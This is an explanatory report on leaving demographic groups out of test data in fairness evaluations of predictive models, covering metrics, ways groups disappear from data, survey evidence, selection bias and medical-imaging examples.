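# Leaving demographic groups out of test data in fairness evaluation

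## What it means to leave a group out of the test data

A fairness evaluation compares how well a predictive model works for different demographic groups, such as people of different races or people with and without a disability. Evaluators sometimes first remove one or more groups, usually small ones, from the test data, a practice called test exclusion. This doesn't change the model, which will still make predictions about people in the missing groups once it is in use. But no one can tell from the results how often those predictions will be wrong.

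Suppose a state health agency has a model that predicts whether a resident has public health insurance. The agency has 30,000 residents' records to test it on, divided into nine racial groups. The two smallest groups have 96 people and 3 people. An analyst deletes both groups' records, about a third of one percent of the total, and calculates error rates for the other seven groups. The agency publishes a table of those seven error rates and doesn't mention the two deleted groups. The table would be the same whether the model misclassified all 99 of the people left out or none of them.

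In a study first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, Jan Simson, Florian Pfisterer and Christoph Kern identified dropping groups from the test data as an evaluation choice separate from dropping them from the training data. They strongly discouraged both. They also found that evaluation choices alone can greatly change a single model's fairness score.

### Terms and measures

Training data are the records from which a model learns. Test data are records the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure how well the finished model works. With 100,000 records, a developer might train on 70,000 and test on the other 30,000. Developers separate the two because a model can do well on records it learned from and badly on new ones.

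A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law prohibits discrimination. The list varies by law. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared six human rights instruments with American fair-lending law and European hiring law. All eight cover race or racial origin, but only five cover disability. A group is the people who share one value of a protected attribute, or one combination of values across several attributes. For example, nine racial categories and two sexes make 18 possible combined groups.

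Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can hide differences between groups. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) imagine a test with 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, in which a system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Its accuracy is 90%. A disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group, would give 100% for A and 0% for B. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting performance for groups defined by combinations of attributes as well as by single attributes. They cite the Gender Shades study, in which three commercial gender classifiers had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall.

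Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. In the insurance example, the model can miss someone who has coverage or wrongly label someone as covered. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive. If 200 people in a group have coverage and the model finds 140 of them, the rate is 0.7. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly labels positive. If 300 people in the group have no coverage and the model labels 60 of them as covered, the rate is 0.2.

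The equalized odds difference (EOD) turns these rates into a single measure of disparity. Write TPR and FPR for the two rates, with a subscript *g* for the group. Then

$$\text{EOD} = \max\left(\max_g \text{TPR}_g - \min_g \text{TPR}_g,\;\; \max_g \text{FPR}_g - \min_g \text{FPR}_g\right)$$

To calculate the equalized odds difference, the evaluator subtracts the lowest true positive rate from the highest, does the same with the false positive rates, and reports the larger gap. A value of 0 means there is no gap, and 1 is the largest gap possible. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example with an orange group and a blue group, whose true positive rates are 0.7 and 0.4 and whose false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the equalized odds difference is 0.3.

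With more than two groups, the evaluator reports the largest gap between any pair. If the example also includes a green group with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, the gap in true positive rate is 0.2 between green and orange, 0.3 between orange and blue, and 0.5 between green and blue. The largest gap in false positive rate is still 0.2, so the equalized odds difference is 0.5. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also subtracts the smallest value from the largest in its disparity measures, and allows for groups that combine race and sex. The health agency's analyst went from nine groups to seven, which removed 99 people and reduced the number of pairs to compare from 36 to 21.

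The equalized odds difference can be computed in other ways. The formula above is the default in Fairlearn, an open-source software library for measuring fairness, but users can choose to average the two gaps (0.25 for orange and blue) or to compare each group with the overall rate instead of with the other groups. Simson and colleagues define their version by the gap in true positive rate alone, so a model with equal true positive rates would score a perfect 0 even if its false positive rates were very unequal. Scores from two reports are therefore comparable only if both use the same version.

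The impact ratio measures selection rather than error, so an evaluator can calculate it without knowing who was qualified. A group's selection rate is the share of its members selected at a given stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets the city's rules for auditing automated hiring tools. In an example from its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) move forward. White applicants are the most selected group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. A ratio of 1 means parity with the most selected group, and lower ratios are worse, whereas a lower equalized odds difference is better.

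When a tool scores applicants without selecting them, auditors in New York replace the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the city's rule, "test data" means any audit data that did not come from actual use of the tool. The phrase has a different meaning in machine learning and in this report.

### Practices that are easy to confuse with test exclusion

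Test exclusion is possible only when the evaluator had records on the group. If nobody collected data on a group, the remedy is to collect some. Four other practices also start from existing records and can look much like test exclusion in a written report. The table shows where one small group's records normally end up under each.

| Practice | In the training data? | In the test data? | Does the group get its own result? |
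|---|---|---|---|
| Test exclusion | Yes or no | No | No |
| Training exclusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pooling | Yes | Yes | No, only the merged category does |
| Removing the attribute as a model input | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator still has the attribute on file |
| Suppression in publication | Yes | Yes | Yes, but readers do not see it |

In training exclusion, the developer removes the group's records from the training data only. The model may do badly on those people because it never learned from them, but the evaluator still tests it on them and can detect the bad performance. Training exclusion and test exclusion often happen together. An analyst who filters the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data removes the group from both, perhaps without thinking of it as two decisions. The phrase "we removed small groups during preprocessing" could describe either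 exclusion or both.

Pooling keeps everyone in the test data but merges several groups into one category, such as "other" or "minority". A small group's errors still count, but only as part of the category's combined result. If the model is 90% accurate for 900 people in a merged category and 50% accurate for the other 100, accuracy for the category is 86%, and a reader can't tell from that figure that the model is wrong about half of the smaller group.

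Simson and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the discarding of groups "filtering" and the merging of groups "aggregating". They examined published papers that used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores from Broward County, Florida, with six racial categories. They could reconstruct how researchers had handled race in 59 papers. Researchers had discarded groups in 38 of these, merged them in 20, and used the data unchanged in one. These counts cover the dataset as a whole and do not separate training from testing.

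A developer may also remove a protected attribute, such as race, from the model's inputs. All 30,000 residents still stay in the health agency's test data, and an evaluator who has kept race in a separate column can still calculate rates for all nine groups. Removing an attribute is confused with leaving out a group mostly because "we excluded race" can describe deleting a column or deleting rows. If the evaluator has deleted the race column altogether, a disaggregated evaluation by race is no longer possible, although everyone's errors still count toward overall accuracy.

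Finally, a blank cell in a published table may be a case of suppression in publication, where the evaluator calculated a figure and then withheld it, perhaps because the group had only three people and readers could easily identify them. A regulator or an internal reviewer can still ask for the figure. The withheld group may also have had the highest or lowest rate used to calculate the published equalized odds difference. After test exclusion, no figure exists for the group, and someone would have to recover its records and run the model on them to produce one.

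### Stated and unstated exclusions

Evaluators usually leave a group out because it has too few people for a stable estimate, they want to protect its members' privacy, they consider its labels unreliable, their metric works only for two groups, or fewer groups are easier to work with.

The health agency did not disclose its exclusion, but some researchers publish their cut-off. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares only groups with at least 25 test records. Its formulas explicitly take the largest and smallest rates from among these groups. Its worst-group accuracy is likewise the model's lowest accuracy on any of these groups.

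*Same Model, Different People* (2026) has a higher cut-off. A group needs 100 test records for its selection rate to count, and for its error rates it also needs at least 30 actual positives and 30 actual negatives. The extra condition makes sense because a true positive rate is calculated only from actual positives, so in a group of 1,000 people with five positives, it depends on five people. Even groups that meet the cut-off can have few positives. In the study's diabetes data, one comparison of true positive rates by race sets 43 hospital encounters that ended in readmission against 31. The cut-off counts encounters rather than patients, and these encounters came from only 38 and 24 patients.

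An evaluator can apply a cut-off of this kind without deleting a small group's records. The records stay in the test data and count toward overall accuracy, but the evaluator skips the group when comparing rates. This has the same effect as deletion on the comparison between groups, but not on overall accuracy, so an evaluator who publishes a cut-off should also state whether overall accuracy includes the groups below it.

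## Finding out which groups are missing

When a report states no cut-off, an evaluator who has the data can find the missing groups by listing every group the system will affect and counting each one at five stages: the population, the collected data, the cleaned data, the test data and the published table of results. If a group is present at one stage and gone at the next, the cause lies between those stages. A reader who has only the report can do part of this check by comparing its group counts with published counts for the same dataset.

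### Listing the groups

The list of groups to check should start from the people the system will make predictions about. A list copied from the dataset's categories leaves out any group the dataset doesn't record. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson and colleagues looked for protected attributes in 36 datasets that fairness researchers use. None of the datasets recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded disability or a health condition, but no experiment in the survey used this information. A broad category can also hide a group. US government data have classified Middle Eastern and North African people as white, so an evaluator who relies on those categories can't tell how a model treats this group.

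Some groups at risk have no legal protection. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI and found that 90% defined groups by protected characteristics, 19% by socioeconomic factors and 14% by clinical ones. In three case studies at Stanford Health Care, talking to stakeholders helped the researchers find vulnerable patients specific to each case. Simson's doctoral thesis, *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (2026), describes a study that asked laypeople how a model should be built. Their input was particularly effective at preventing populations from being left out. Both results suggest asking staff and affected people which groups to test before anyone opens the data.

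### Counting each group at every stage

*Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that counts the people in each demographic group after each exclusion. The paper demonstrates it on a hypothetical study of heart strain and death among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records from intensive care units at more than 200 US hospitals. The study excludes patients with known heart disease, then those without sepsis, then those with no result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

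| Group | All patients | No known heart disease | With sepsis | With a troponin result | Share kept in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98,333 | 91,642 | 13,387 | 933 | 7.0% |
| African American | 14,705 | 13,216 | 1,810 | 102 | 5.6% |
| Other or unknown | 5,979 | 5,497 | 822 | 33 | 4.0% |
| Hispanic | 4,714 | 4,327 | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Asian | 2,152 | 1,988 | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
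| Native American | 867 | 819 | 143 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Total | 126,750 | 117,489 | 17,161 | 1,094 | 6.4% |

None of the three exclusions uses race as a criterion, but the last one keeps white patients at four times the rate of Hispanic patients. If a team built a model from the remaining 1,094 records and set aside 30% of them for testing, it could expect the test data to include three Hispanic patients and one or two Native American patients.

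The evaluator needs raw counts as well as percentages. When the researchers narrow the data to sepsis patients, the Native American share rises slightly, from 0.7% to 0.8%, while the number of Native American patients falls from 819 to 143. Equiflow's standardized mean difference, which measures how much the make-up of the sample has changed, is 0 for race at this step, but an error rate for Native American patients would now be based on far fewer people. Equiflow also has an optional setting that displays only the most common categories and merges the rest into "Other", which anyone looking for missing groups should leave off.

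The group counts at each stage should add up to the total. The race counts above do so at all four stages. In the same table, however, Ellen and colleagues' second-stage counts of women and men add up to 122,219, although the sample size is 117,489. An excess suggests that one of the figures comes from a different version of the data. A shortfall usually means that some people have no recorded value and so aren't counted in any row.

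The evaluator then has to explain every drop. A useful record gives the number of people lost from each group, the line of code that removed them, the reason, and whether the system will make predictions about them. If a hospital will use a model only for patients with sepsis, removing everyone else from the test data does no harm. But most sepsis patients in the table had no troponin result, so a hospital that used the model for all sepsis patients would be relying on a test that left most of them out.

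Sometimes an evaluator cannot find out which groups are missing from the test data. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) describes software that finds conditions of old age in hospital documents. The organizations that controlled the data did not let the researchers link documents to patient identifiers, because this might reveal who the patients were. The researchers therefore could not compare the software's performance between any demographic groups. They explain this in the paper and list the groups a later evaluation should cover, including people who need an interpreter and people living in care homes.

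### How people disappear from the data

People usually drop out of an evaluation by one of five routes. Each leaves a different trace.

| Route | Trace in the code | Trace in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit filter | A line that keeps or drops certain categories | Fewer groups than the source dataset has |
| Deletion of incomplete rows | A command such as `dropna`, with no group named | The phrase "complete cases", or an unexplained fall in sample size |
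| "Unknown" left out of the calculation | A grouping command that skips blanks | Group counts that add up to less than the total |
| Testing on part of the population | A filter on place or citizenship, or nothing if the data arrived that way | A data description that names one county, hospital or legal status |
| Minimum group size | A number in a settings file or a function's defaults | A footnote giving the cut-off, or small groups missing without comment |

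Missing groups are easiest to find when an explicit filter removes them. In a Carnegie Mellon University statistics assignment, students remove arrestees who are neither Black nor white from the COMPAS criminal-risk data. The instructions then define "everyone" as all the Black and white arrestees. The students know this, but someone who saw only their results could think a figure for "everyone" included Hispanic and Asian arrestees.

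A filter may also select groups by size without naming them. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) includes rules that drop the two smallest groups or keep the two largest. Searching the code for the names of racial groups would not reveal such a rule, and the rule could remove different groups if the data changed. The reliable check is to count the groups before and after the filter runs.

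Filters on other fields can remove a group almost by accident. The news organization ProPublica compiled the COMPAS data, which has 7,214 rows. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) counts 32 Asian and 18 Native American people among them. Analysts usually remove rows they consider unusable. The code in FairLens' *COMPAS Recidivism*, a guide to an open-source fairness library, requires among other things that the arrest fall within 30 days of the risk screening. The usual filter leaves 6,172 rows, in which Responsibly's *Fairness Analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica*, a guide to another such library, counts 31 Asian and 11 Native American people. The filter removes 14% of all rows but 7 of the 18 Native American people. With numbers this small the difference could be chance, but a group of 11 is harder to evaluate than a group of 18 whatever the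 cause. Responsibly applies the filter automatically when a user loads the data, so the filter may not appear in the user's own code.

Evaluators can handle incomplete data without deleting rows. The software for preparing fairness datasets in *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) fills in missing values by default, but it can also delete the incomplete rows or the whole column. Row deletion harms some groups more than others because people who face barriers to care have fewer tests and therefore more blanks in their records. Ellen and colleagues cite a study of more than 37 million emergency visits in which Hispanic patients' odds of getting a troponin test were about 8% lower than white patients'. The gap in Ellen and colleagues' own table is much larger, and may partly reflect which hospitals recorded the test.

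People whose race is unknown can be in the data but left out of the comparison. When pandas, the standard Python library for data tables, splits records into groups, it leaves out those with blank values unless the analyst changes a setting. The people left out are unlikely to be a random sample. According to *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025), the share of missing race data can vary widely between racial groups in one dataset. In the intensive care data, "other or unknown" is a larger category than Hispanic.

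Leaving out a mixed category such as "Other" can change whether a model passes a fairness test. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (2026) compared how often models gave different racial groups a favorable prediction, using data from 112,077 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. The models passed this test for Black patients compared with white patients and failed it only for "Other," a mixed category with less than 6% of the patients. That category may have included people whose race was misclassified or not self-identified, but an evaluator who excluded it for that reason would have reported no failure.

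An evaluator may also test on only part of the population, because some people are easier to reach or because the system later moves to a new place. The COMPAS dataset covers a single Florida county. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern tried testing their health insurance model only in Los Angeles, only in San Francisco and only on US citizens, among other options. Testing only on citizens removes non-citizens of every race, so the racial groups with the largest share of non-citizens shrink the most. If the data contained only citizens to begin with, no code removed the non-citizens, and an evaluator can find the gap only by comparing the data with the population.

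A minimum group size may be an explicit choice, like the cut-offs of 25 and 100 records described earlier, or a default that the analyst never looked at. Some rules, such as New York City's hiring-audit rule, use a share of the data instead. To find out which groups were excluded, the evaluator can set the minimum to one record and run the comparison again. Any group that appears only in the second run was below the cut-off.

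### How often researchers leave groups out

The best evidence on how often demographic groups are left out of test data comes from the survey in *Lazy Data Practices*, which covers 142 publications from fairness and machine learning venues between 2014 and mid-2021. Simson and colleagues counted each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment, for a total of 280. They read each paper, its appendices and its code, and searched online for code if the paper didn't link to any.

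COMPAS appeared in 69 of the publications, and the surveyors could reconstruct how 59 of them handled race. All but one of the 59 discarded or merged groups, and 53 were left with only two. Most often, researchers kept the African-American and Caucasian categories and discarded everyone else. Others merged everyone who was not African-American into "Other", which put white and Native American people in the same category. None of the publications that altered the racial categories kept Asian or Native American people as separate groups, so only one of the 59 had the data to report an error rate for either.

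Small group sizes explain only part of this. The usual COMPAS filter leaves 6,172 people, of whom 509 are Hispanic. That is far above the cut-offs of 25 and 100, although a cut-off on actual positives could still exclude them. Keeping only Black and white people removes those 509 and 385 others, or 14% of the data. Simson and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer two groups partly because many fairness methods are more practical with two, and partly because using two makes methods easier to compare.

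Poor documentation makes such choices hard to detect. Of the 280 experiments, 262 involved a prediction task. In 41 of these (16%), the surveyors could not work out what the model was predicting, and in 23 (9%) they could not work out which attributes the researchers treated as protected. Half of the 262 did not adequately document their input features. The surveyors had too little information to identify the features in 98 and had to guess in another 34. Source code that matched the published analysis was available for 108 of the 280 experiments (39%).

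Even a clear description can be wrong. Ten of the 22 publications that used the German Credit dataset reported taking people's sex or gender from one of its columns, although that column does not contain enough information to determine it. Readers could catch this error only because the researchers described what they did. In a separate experiment on bank marketing data, Simson and colleagues found that differences in data preparation can change which model looks fairest.

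The survey covers research papers and does not include interviews with practitioners or examine how companies evaluate their systems. It also covers only data in table form, and its detailed count of discarded groups covers only race in one dataset. A follow-up check of papers from two 2023 conferences tested whether habits had changed. Eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same, though COMPAS had fallen from 25% of uses to 12.5%. Researchers still rarely studied disability, and no paper in the check studied religion. The check recorded which datasets and attributes researchers used, but did not recount how many had discarded groups.

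### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests the habit persists, though it measures slightly different things. The 2025 paper *Bias Begins with Data* shares three authors with the earlier survey, which criticized two-group data. It compared seven methods for reducing bias on 44 datasets, training 5,440 models. Because some of the methods required two-valued data, the researchers converted the datasets to that form, which by default merges each protected attribute into a majority and a minority. They pooled small groups instead of deleting them, and they published the software that does the merging.

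Several reviews in health research have counted how many studies report results by group. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026) covers 121 studies. Eight (6.6%) reported performance by race, ethnicity, sex or socioeconomic status, or took steps to reduce bias. Another eight acknowledged possible disparities without testing for them, and the remaining 105 did not mention equity. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) found that comparisons of performance by sex or race were somewhat common among highly cited models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, but formal fairness metrics were rare.

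Skin cancer research shows why these figures can't be read as counts of how often groups were left out of test data. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) reviews 37 earlier reviews. One of those found 22 studies in which people with skin of color made up at least 10% of the training data, and none of the 22 reported performance by skin type. Another found that 1 study in 114 reported performance across all skin types. Researchers may well have had darker-skinned patients in their test data and never calculated a separate result for them. Either way, patients can't find out how well the system works on skin like theirs, but the problem is much easier to fix if those patients were tested and the records still exist.

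Outsiders often can't tell which of the two happened. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (2025) notes that many cancer studies did not publish their training or validation data, so the reviewers could not check who was in them. The reviews therefore support only the conclusion that missing results for demographic groups remain common in health AI. The share caused by deleting people from the test data is unknown.

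### When a group is present but its records are unrepresentative

A group can have enough people in the test data and still get a misleading result. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that results for separate groups may be invalid if the data come from a selective sample. The problem arises when a person's chance of being in the data depends on the outcome the model is meant to predict, especially when that dependence differs between groups.

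One of their simulations has two groups. People with positive outcomes have a 50% chance of entering the data in the first group and a 25% chance in the second. People with negative outcomes have an 80% chance in both. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 400 of them positive. The data will then contain about 200 positives and 480 negatives from the first group, and about 100 positives and 480 negatives from the second. With 680 and 580 records, neither group looks small or missing. But the share of positives, which is 40% in both groups, appears to be 29% in the first group and 17% in the second.

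The same distortion affects predictions for individuals. Let *p* be a person's true probability of a positive outcome and *p′* the probability among similar people in the selected data. If positives enter the data with probability *s*₁ and negatives with probability *s*₀, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{s_1}{s_0} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The selection multiplies the odds by 0.625 in the first group and by about 0.31 in the second. For someone whose true risk is 50%, a model that fits the selected data perfectly will estimate 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. If the test data were selected the same way, these estimates will look accurate for both groups, even though both are too low and the second is much further off.

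To see the error, Pfohl and colleagues trained models on 50,000 selected records and tested them on 20,000 records from the full population. They also tried two other kinds of selection. According to their analysis, which the simulations supported, a model that uses group membership as an input still gives accurate risk estimates when selection depends only on its other inputs. When selection depends only on the outcome, the estimates are wrong to the same extent in both groups. When it depends on both outcome and group, as in the example, the size of the error differs between groups.

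In the example, selection is random among the positives of each group, so a given model's true positive rate is the same in the selected data as in the population, apart from sampling error. The same is true of its false positive rate, and therefore of the equalized odds difference. Accuracy and selection rates change because they depend on the mix of positives and negatives.

Even the true positive rate becomes unreliable if the selected positives differ from the others. In the intensive care data, including only patients with a troponin result raised the average severity score from 69.0 to 76.3. If a model identifies the sickest patients most reliably, its true positive rate will be higher among tested patients than among all sepsis patients. The measured gap between groups will also be wrong if doctors test only the sickest patients in one group but test more widely in another.

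Evaluators can catch some of this by splitting each group's count by outcome, and by traits such as age and severity. In the example, the negatives fall from 600 to 480 in both groups, while the positives fall from 400 to 200 in one and to 100 in the other. This comparison works only if someone recorded outcomes before the selection. Often outcomes are known only for people in the data. Pfohl and colleagues point out that evaluators then can't detect the bias from the data unless they know how the selection worked. They have to state an assumption about how people entered the data or, better, find out the outcomes for a random sample of those left out.

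## Separating removal from training and removal from testing

Once an evaluator knows that a group has disappeared, they need to find out whether its records are missing from the training data, the test data or both.

### The four combinations

The developer's choice about training determines the predictions, and the evaluator's choice about testing determines what a reader of the report can learn.

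| Training | Testing | The model | The group's members | The report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Learns from the group | Get predictions from a model that has seen people like them | Gives the group's error rate |
| Dropped | Kept | Never learns from the group | May get worse predictions | Gives the group's error rate, including any harm from the training exclusion |
| Kept | Dropped | Learns from the group | Get the same predictions as if the evaluator had tested on them | Gives no result for the group |
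| Dropped | Dropped | Never learns from the group | May get worse predictions | Gives no result for the group |

In an invented example, the test data hold 10,000 records: 7,000 from group A, 2,800 from group B and 200 from group C. The model is correct on 92% of records from A and 90% from B. It is correct on 75% of records from C if its training data included group C, and 60% if not. To keep the arithmetic simple, leaving C out of training does not change the model's accuracy on A or B in this example. The gap below is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest.

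| C in training? | C in testing? | Accuracy for C | Wrong predictions among the 200 | True gap | Gap in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 50 | 17 points | 17 points |
| No | Yes | 60% | 80 | 32 points | 32 points |
| Yes | No | 75% | 50 | 17 points | 2 points |
| No | No | 60% | 80 | 32 points | 2 points |

Leaving C out of the training data causes 30 extra mistakes among these 200 people. If a state used the model on a million residents with the same mix of groups, 20,000 of them would belong to C, and the model would be wrong about 8,000 of those instead of 5,000. But if the test data includes C, the developer sees a gap of 32 points, adds C's records to the training data, tests again and sees the gap fall to 17.

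Leaving C out of the test data changes none of these predictions but removes the evidence, because the reported gap is 2 points whether or not the developer trained on C. A developer who added C to the training data would see no improvement in the results and might reasonably conclude that the work had been pointless. Dropping C from both sets causes the 30 extra mistakes and hides all 80 from the report.

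Leaving a group out of the test data can affect predictions unless the model is already final. Developers often compare several candidate models before choosing one, usually on a third set of records called validation data. Suppose one candidate has the accuracies above (92% for A, 90% for B and 75% for C) and another scores 93%, 91% and 60%. A developer whose results leave out C will choose the second candidate, which is one point more accurate for A and B but 15 points less accurate for C. An evaluator who finds a group missing from the test data should ask whether it was also missing when the developer chose the model.

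A model can perform poorly for a group even when that group's records stay in the training data. Some training methods are designed to protect the group the model serves worst, but they require a list of groups to protect. One of them, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), trains the model to reduce its error on the worst-performing group on the list. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) explains formally why this gives no direct control over errors in a group that is in the data but not on the list. The model may even perform worse for such a group than it would under ordinary training.

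### Why groups usually disappear from both

Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) write in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* that when developers exclude a group, it is typically missing from both training and evaluation. They point out that this hides any problems the exclusion causes for the group. They are describing common practice rather than reporting a measured frequency.

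Removing a group from both the training and test data is the easy option, because a filter that runs before the split affects both sets. To avoid this, the analyst can split the data first and filter only the training set.

Removing a group from the training data can cause a technical problem that tempts people to remove it from the test data too. If race is one of the model's inputs and the training data contain nobody from group C, the software may be unable to process the value "C". The standard tool for converting categories to numbers in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, stops with an error by default when it receives a category that was not in the training data. Deleting C's test records avoids the error. But the finished system will receive the same value as soon as a member of C applies for something, so the developer has to decide how the system should handle it and then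 test that.

It also helps to decide separately whether to remove a group from training and whether to remove it from testing. Simson and colleagues asked members of the public to design a model and let them choose which racial groups to include in training. They then asked anyone who left a group out whether to leave it out of the evaluation too. A development team could put the same two questions in its review form, with a space for the reason after each.

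### When training exclusion can be defended

In their 2024 study of health insurance predictions, Simson and colleagues list three reasons developers give for dropping small groups: protecting privacy, avoiding unreliable data, and making the model easier to interpret. None of these is a strong reason to drop the groups from testing as well.

Privacy can be a good reason to exclude a group from training data. A trained model can sometimes reveal details of the records it learned from, and members of a very small group are easier to identify. The model doesn't learn from test records, so it can't reveal them in this way. The evaluator can run the test in a secure environment and leave the group's result unpublished if the group is tiny.

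Unreliable labels can also justify removing a group from the training data. If a clinic often recorded the wrong diagnosis for one group, training on those records would teach the model the clinic's mistakes. Testing against the same labels would also be misleading, but the evaluator can more easily afford to correct them, because having experts check 200 test records costs far less than having them check thousands of training records.

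Ease of interpretation is the weakest of the three. It benefits the developer, while the excluded group bears any cost.

Scarcity is another reason to leave a group out of the training data but keep it in the test data. If a group has only 100 records, a 70/30 split leaves 30 for testing, too few for a precise estimate. A developer might decide that training on the other 70 would do little to improve the model and put all 100 in the test data.

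All these arguments are stronger if the model does just as well without the group's records, and sometimes it does. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took models they had already trained on a random sample of a dataset and trained them further on 11 different mixes of two groups. One group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while the total number of records stayed the same. On chest X-rays, the model did as well on older patients when this further training included none of them as when it included nobody else. On photographs of skin lesions, by contrast, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none from that source during the further training. (That group was defined by where the images came from, not by who the patients were.)

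The researchers then tried to predict which groups would suffer. A group's share of the original training data, the model's starting performance on the group, and an imbalance between positive and negative cases were not reliable predictors. The difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups was a better one. Alloula and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that if a model represents the two groups almost identically, retraining its final layer on a different mix can't change the accuracy for either group by much. They also cite two studies of medical images in which a model's performance on women stayed the same, and sometimes fell, as the share of images from women rose.

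These results probably understate the harm of removing a group entirely. The models had first been trained on a random sample of everyone, so even those with 0% of the group in their further training had already been trained on some of its records. The researchers also replaced the missing records with records from the other group, whereas a developer who deletes a group ends up with less data.

Excluding a group from training can cause anything from no loss of accuracy to a serious one, and the group's size does not predict how large the loss will be. A developer who excludes a group from training therefore needs a full test more than one who includes it. Training on a group gives some reason to expect the model to work for it, but if the group was excluded, the test is the only evidence of whether it does.

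Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, show what such a test can add. They trained a model on images of gut biopsies from 8,421 adults and no children, then tested it on 708 children at two hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. One summary measure, the probability that the model scores a random patient with celiac disease higher than a random patient without it, was nearly the same in adults (99.1%) and children (98.8%).

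The true positive rate fell further, from 89.3% to 80.2%. The model missed 17 of the 86 children with the disease, compared with about 9 if it had matched the adult rate. With so few cases, the rate for children is uncertain, with a plausible range of 71% to 87%. The study also can't show how much smaller the drop would have been if the model had been trained on children. But the test did suggest a safer way to use the model. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a predicted probability between 10% and 65% as inconclusive. Among the 604 children outside that range, the model missed no case of celiac disease. A hospital could therefore rely on the model for clear results and send the rest to a pathologist. It could not have justified this rule without testing the model on children.

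### Training exclusion in the 2024 multiverse study

Simson and colleagues designed one part of their 2024 study to isolate the effect of leaving groups out of training data. They trained models under all 61,440 combinations of nine design decisions. One decision was which racial groups to exclude from training. Every group stayed in the test data, and the researchers evaluated every model in the same way.

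| Rule for the training data | Share of training data dropped |
|---|---|
| Keep every group | 0% |
| Drop the smallest group | 0.01% |
| Drop the two smallest groups | 0.33% |
| Drop the category "Some Other Race alone" | 15.81% |
| Keep only the two largest groups | 27.45% |

The last two rules also remove larger groups. One discards almost a sixth of the training data and the other more than a quarter.

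The researchers then worked out how much of the variation in the equalized odds difference came from each decision and each combination of decisions. How the developer split the data into training and test sets accounted for 37.5%. Another 31.3% came from the interaction between the split and the cut-off for turning a score into a prediction. Leaving groups out of training was not among the ten most influential decisions or combinations, the tenth of which explained only 0.5%.

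Training exclusion may still have done harm, because the equalized odds difference depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. The smallest racial group made up about one record in 10,000, so its rates in the test data are calculated from only a handful of people and can easily be 0 or 1 by chance. When a group that small determines the largest gap, a larger group can lose many points of accuracy without changing the score. To find out whether training exclusion hurt the people it removed, an evaluator has to compare those people's error rates with and without it, as in the example of group C.

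### Large errors found by adding a group to the test

The clearest recent evidence comes from medical imaging, where developers have built most AI tools for adults. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran adult-trained models on children's scans without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance in children. The largest drop was in detecting lung nodules (small growths). The models had found 68% to 100% of nodules in adults, but found 26% to 68% in children. Across all tasks, results were worst for children aged two and under.

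The evidence is limited because many of the studies used patients from one hospital or with rare diseases, and some studies shared patients. Two of the chest CT papers, which share a dataset, left out children under 12. Given the results for the youngest children elsewhere in the review, the tools may look better in those papers than they would across all ages.

Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, show how such errors arise. They used four sets of chest X-rays, almost all from adults, to train models to detect an enlarged heart. They then tested the models on healthy children aged ten and under, whose hearts are larger relative to the chest than adults' hearts. The models wrongly detected an enlarged heart more often in younger children, whichever dataset they were trained on. The children's X-rays all came from one hospital in Vietnam,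 so differences between hospitals could explain some of the errors, but not the rise in errors among younger children. Adjusting the contrast of the images to match the adult ones did not solve the problem.

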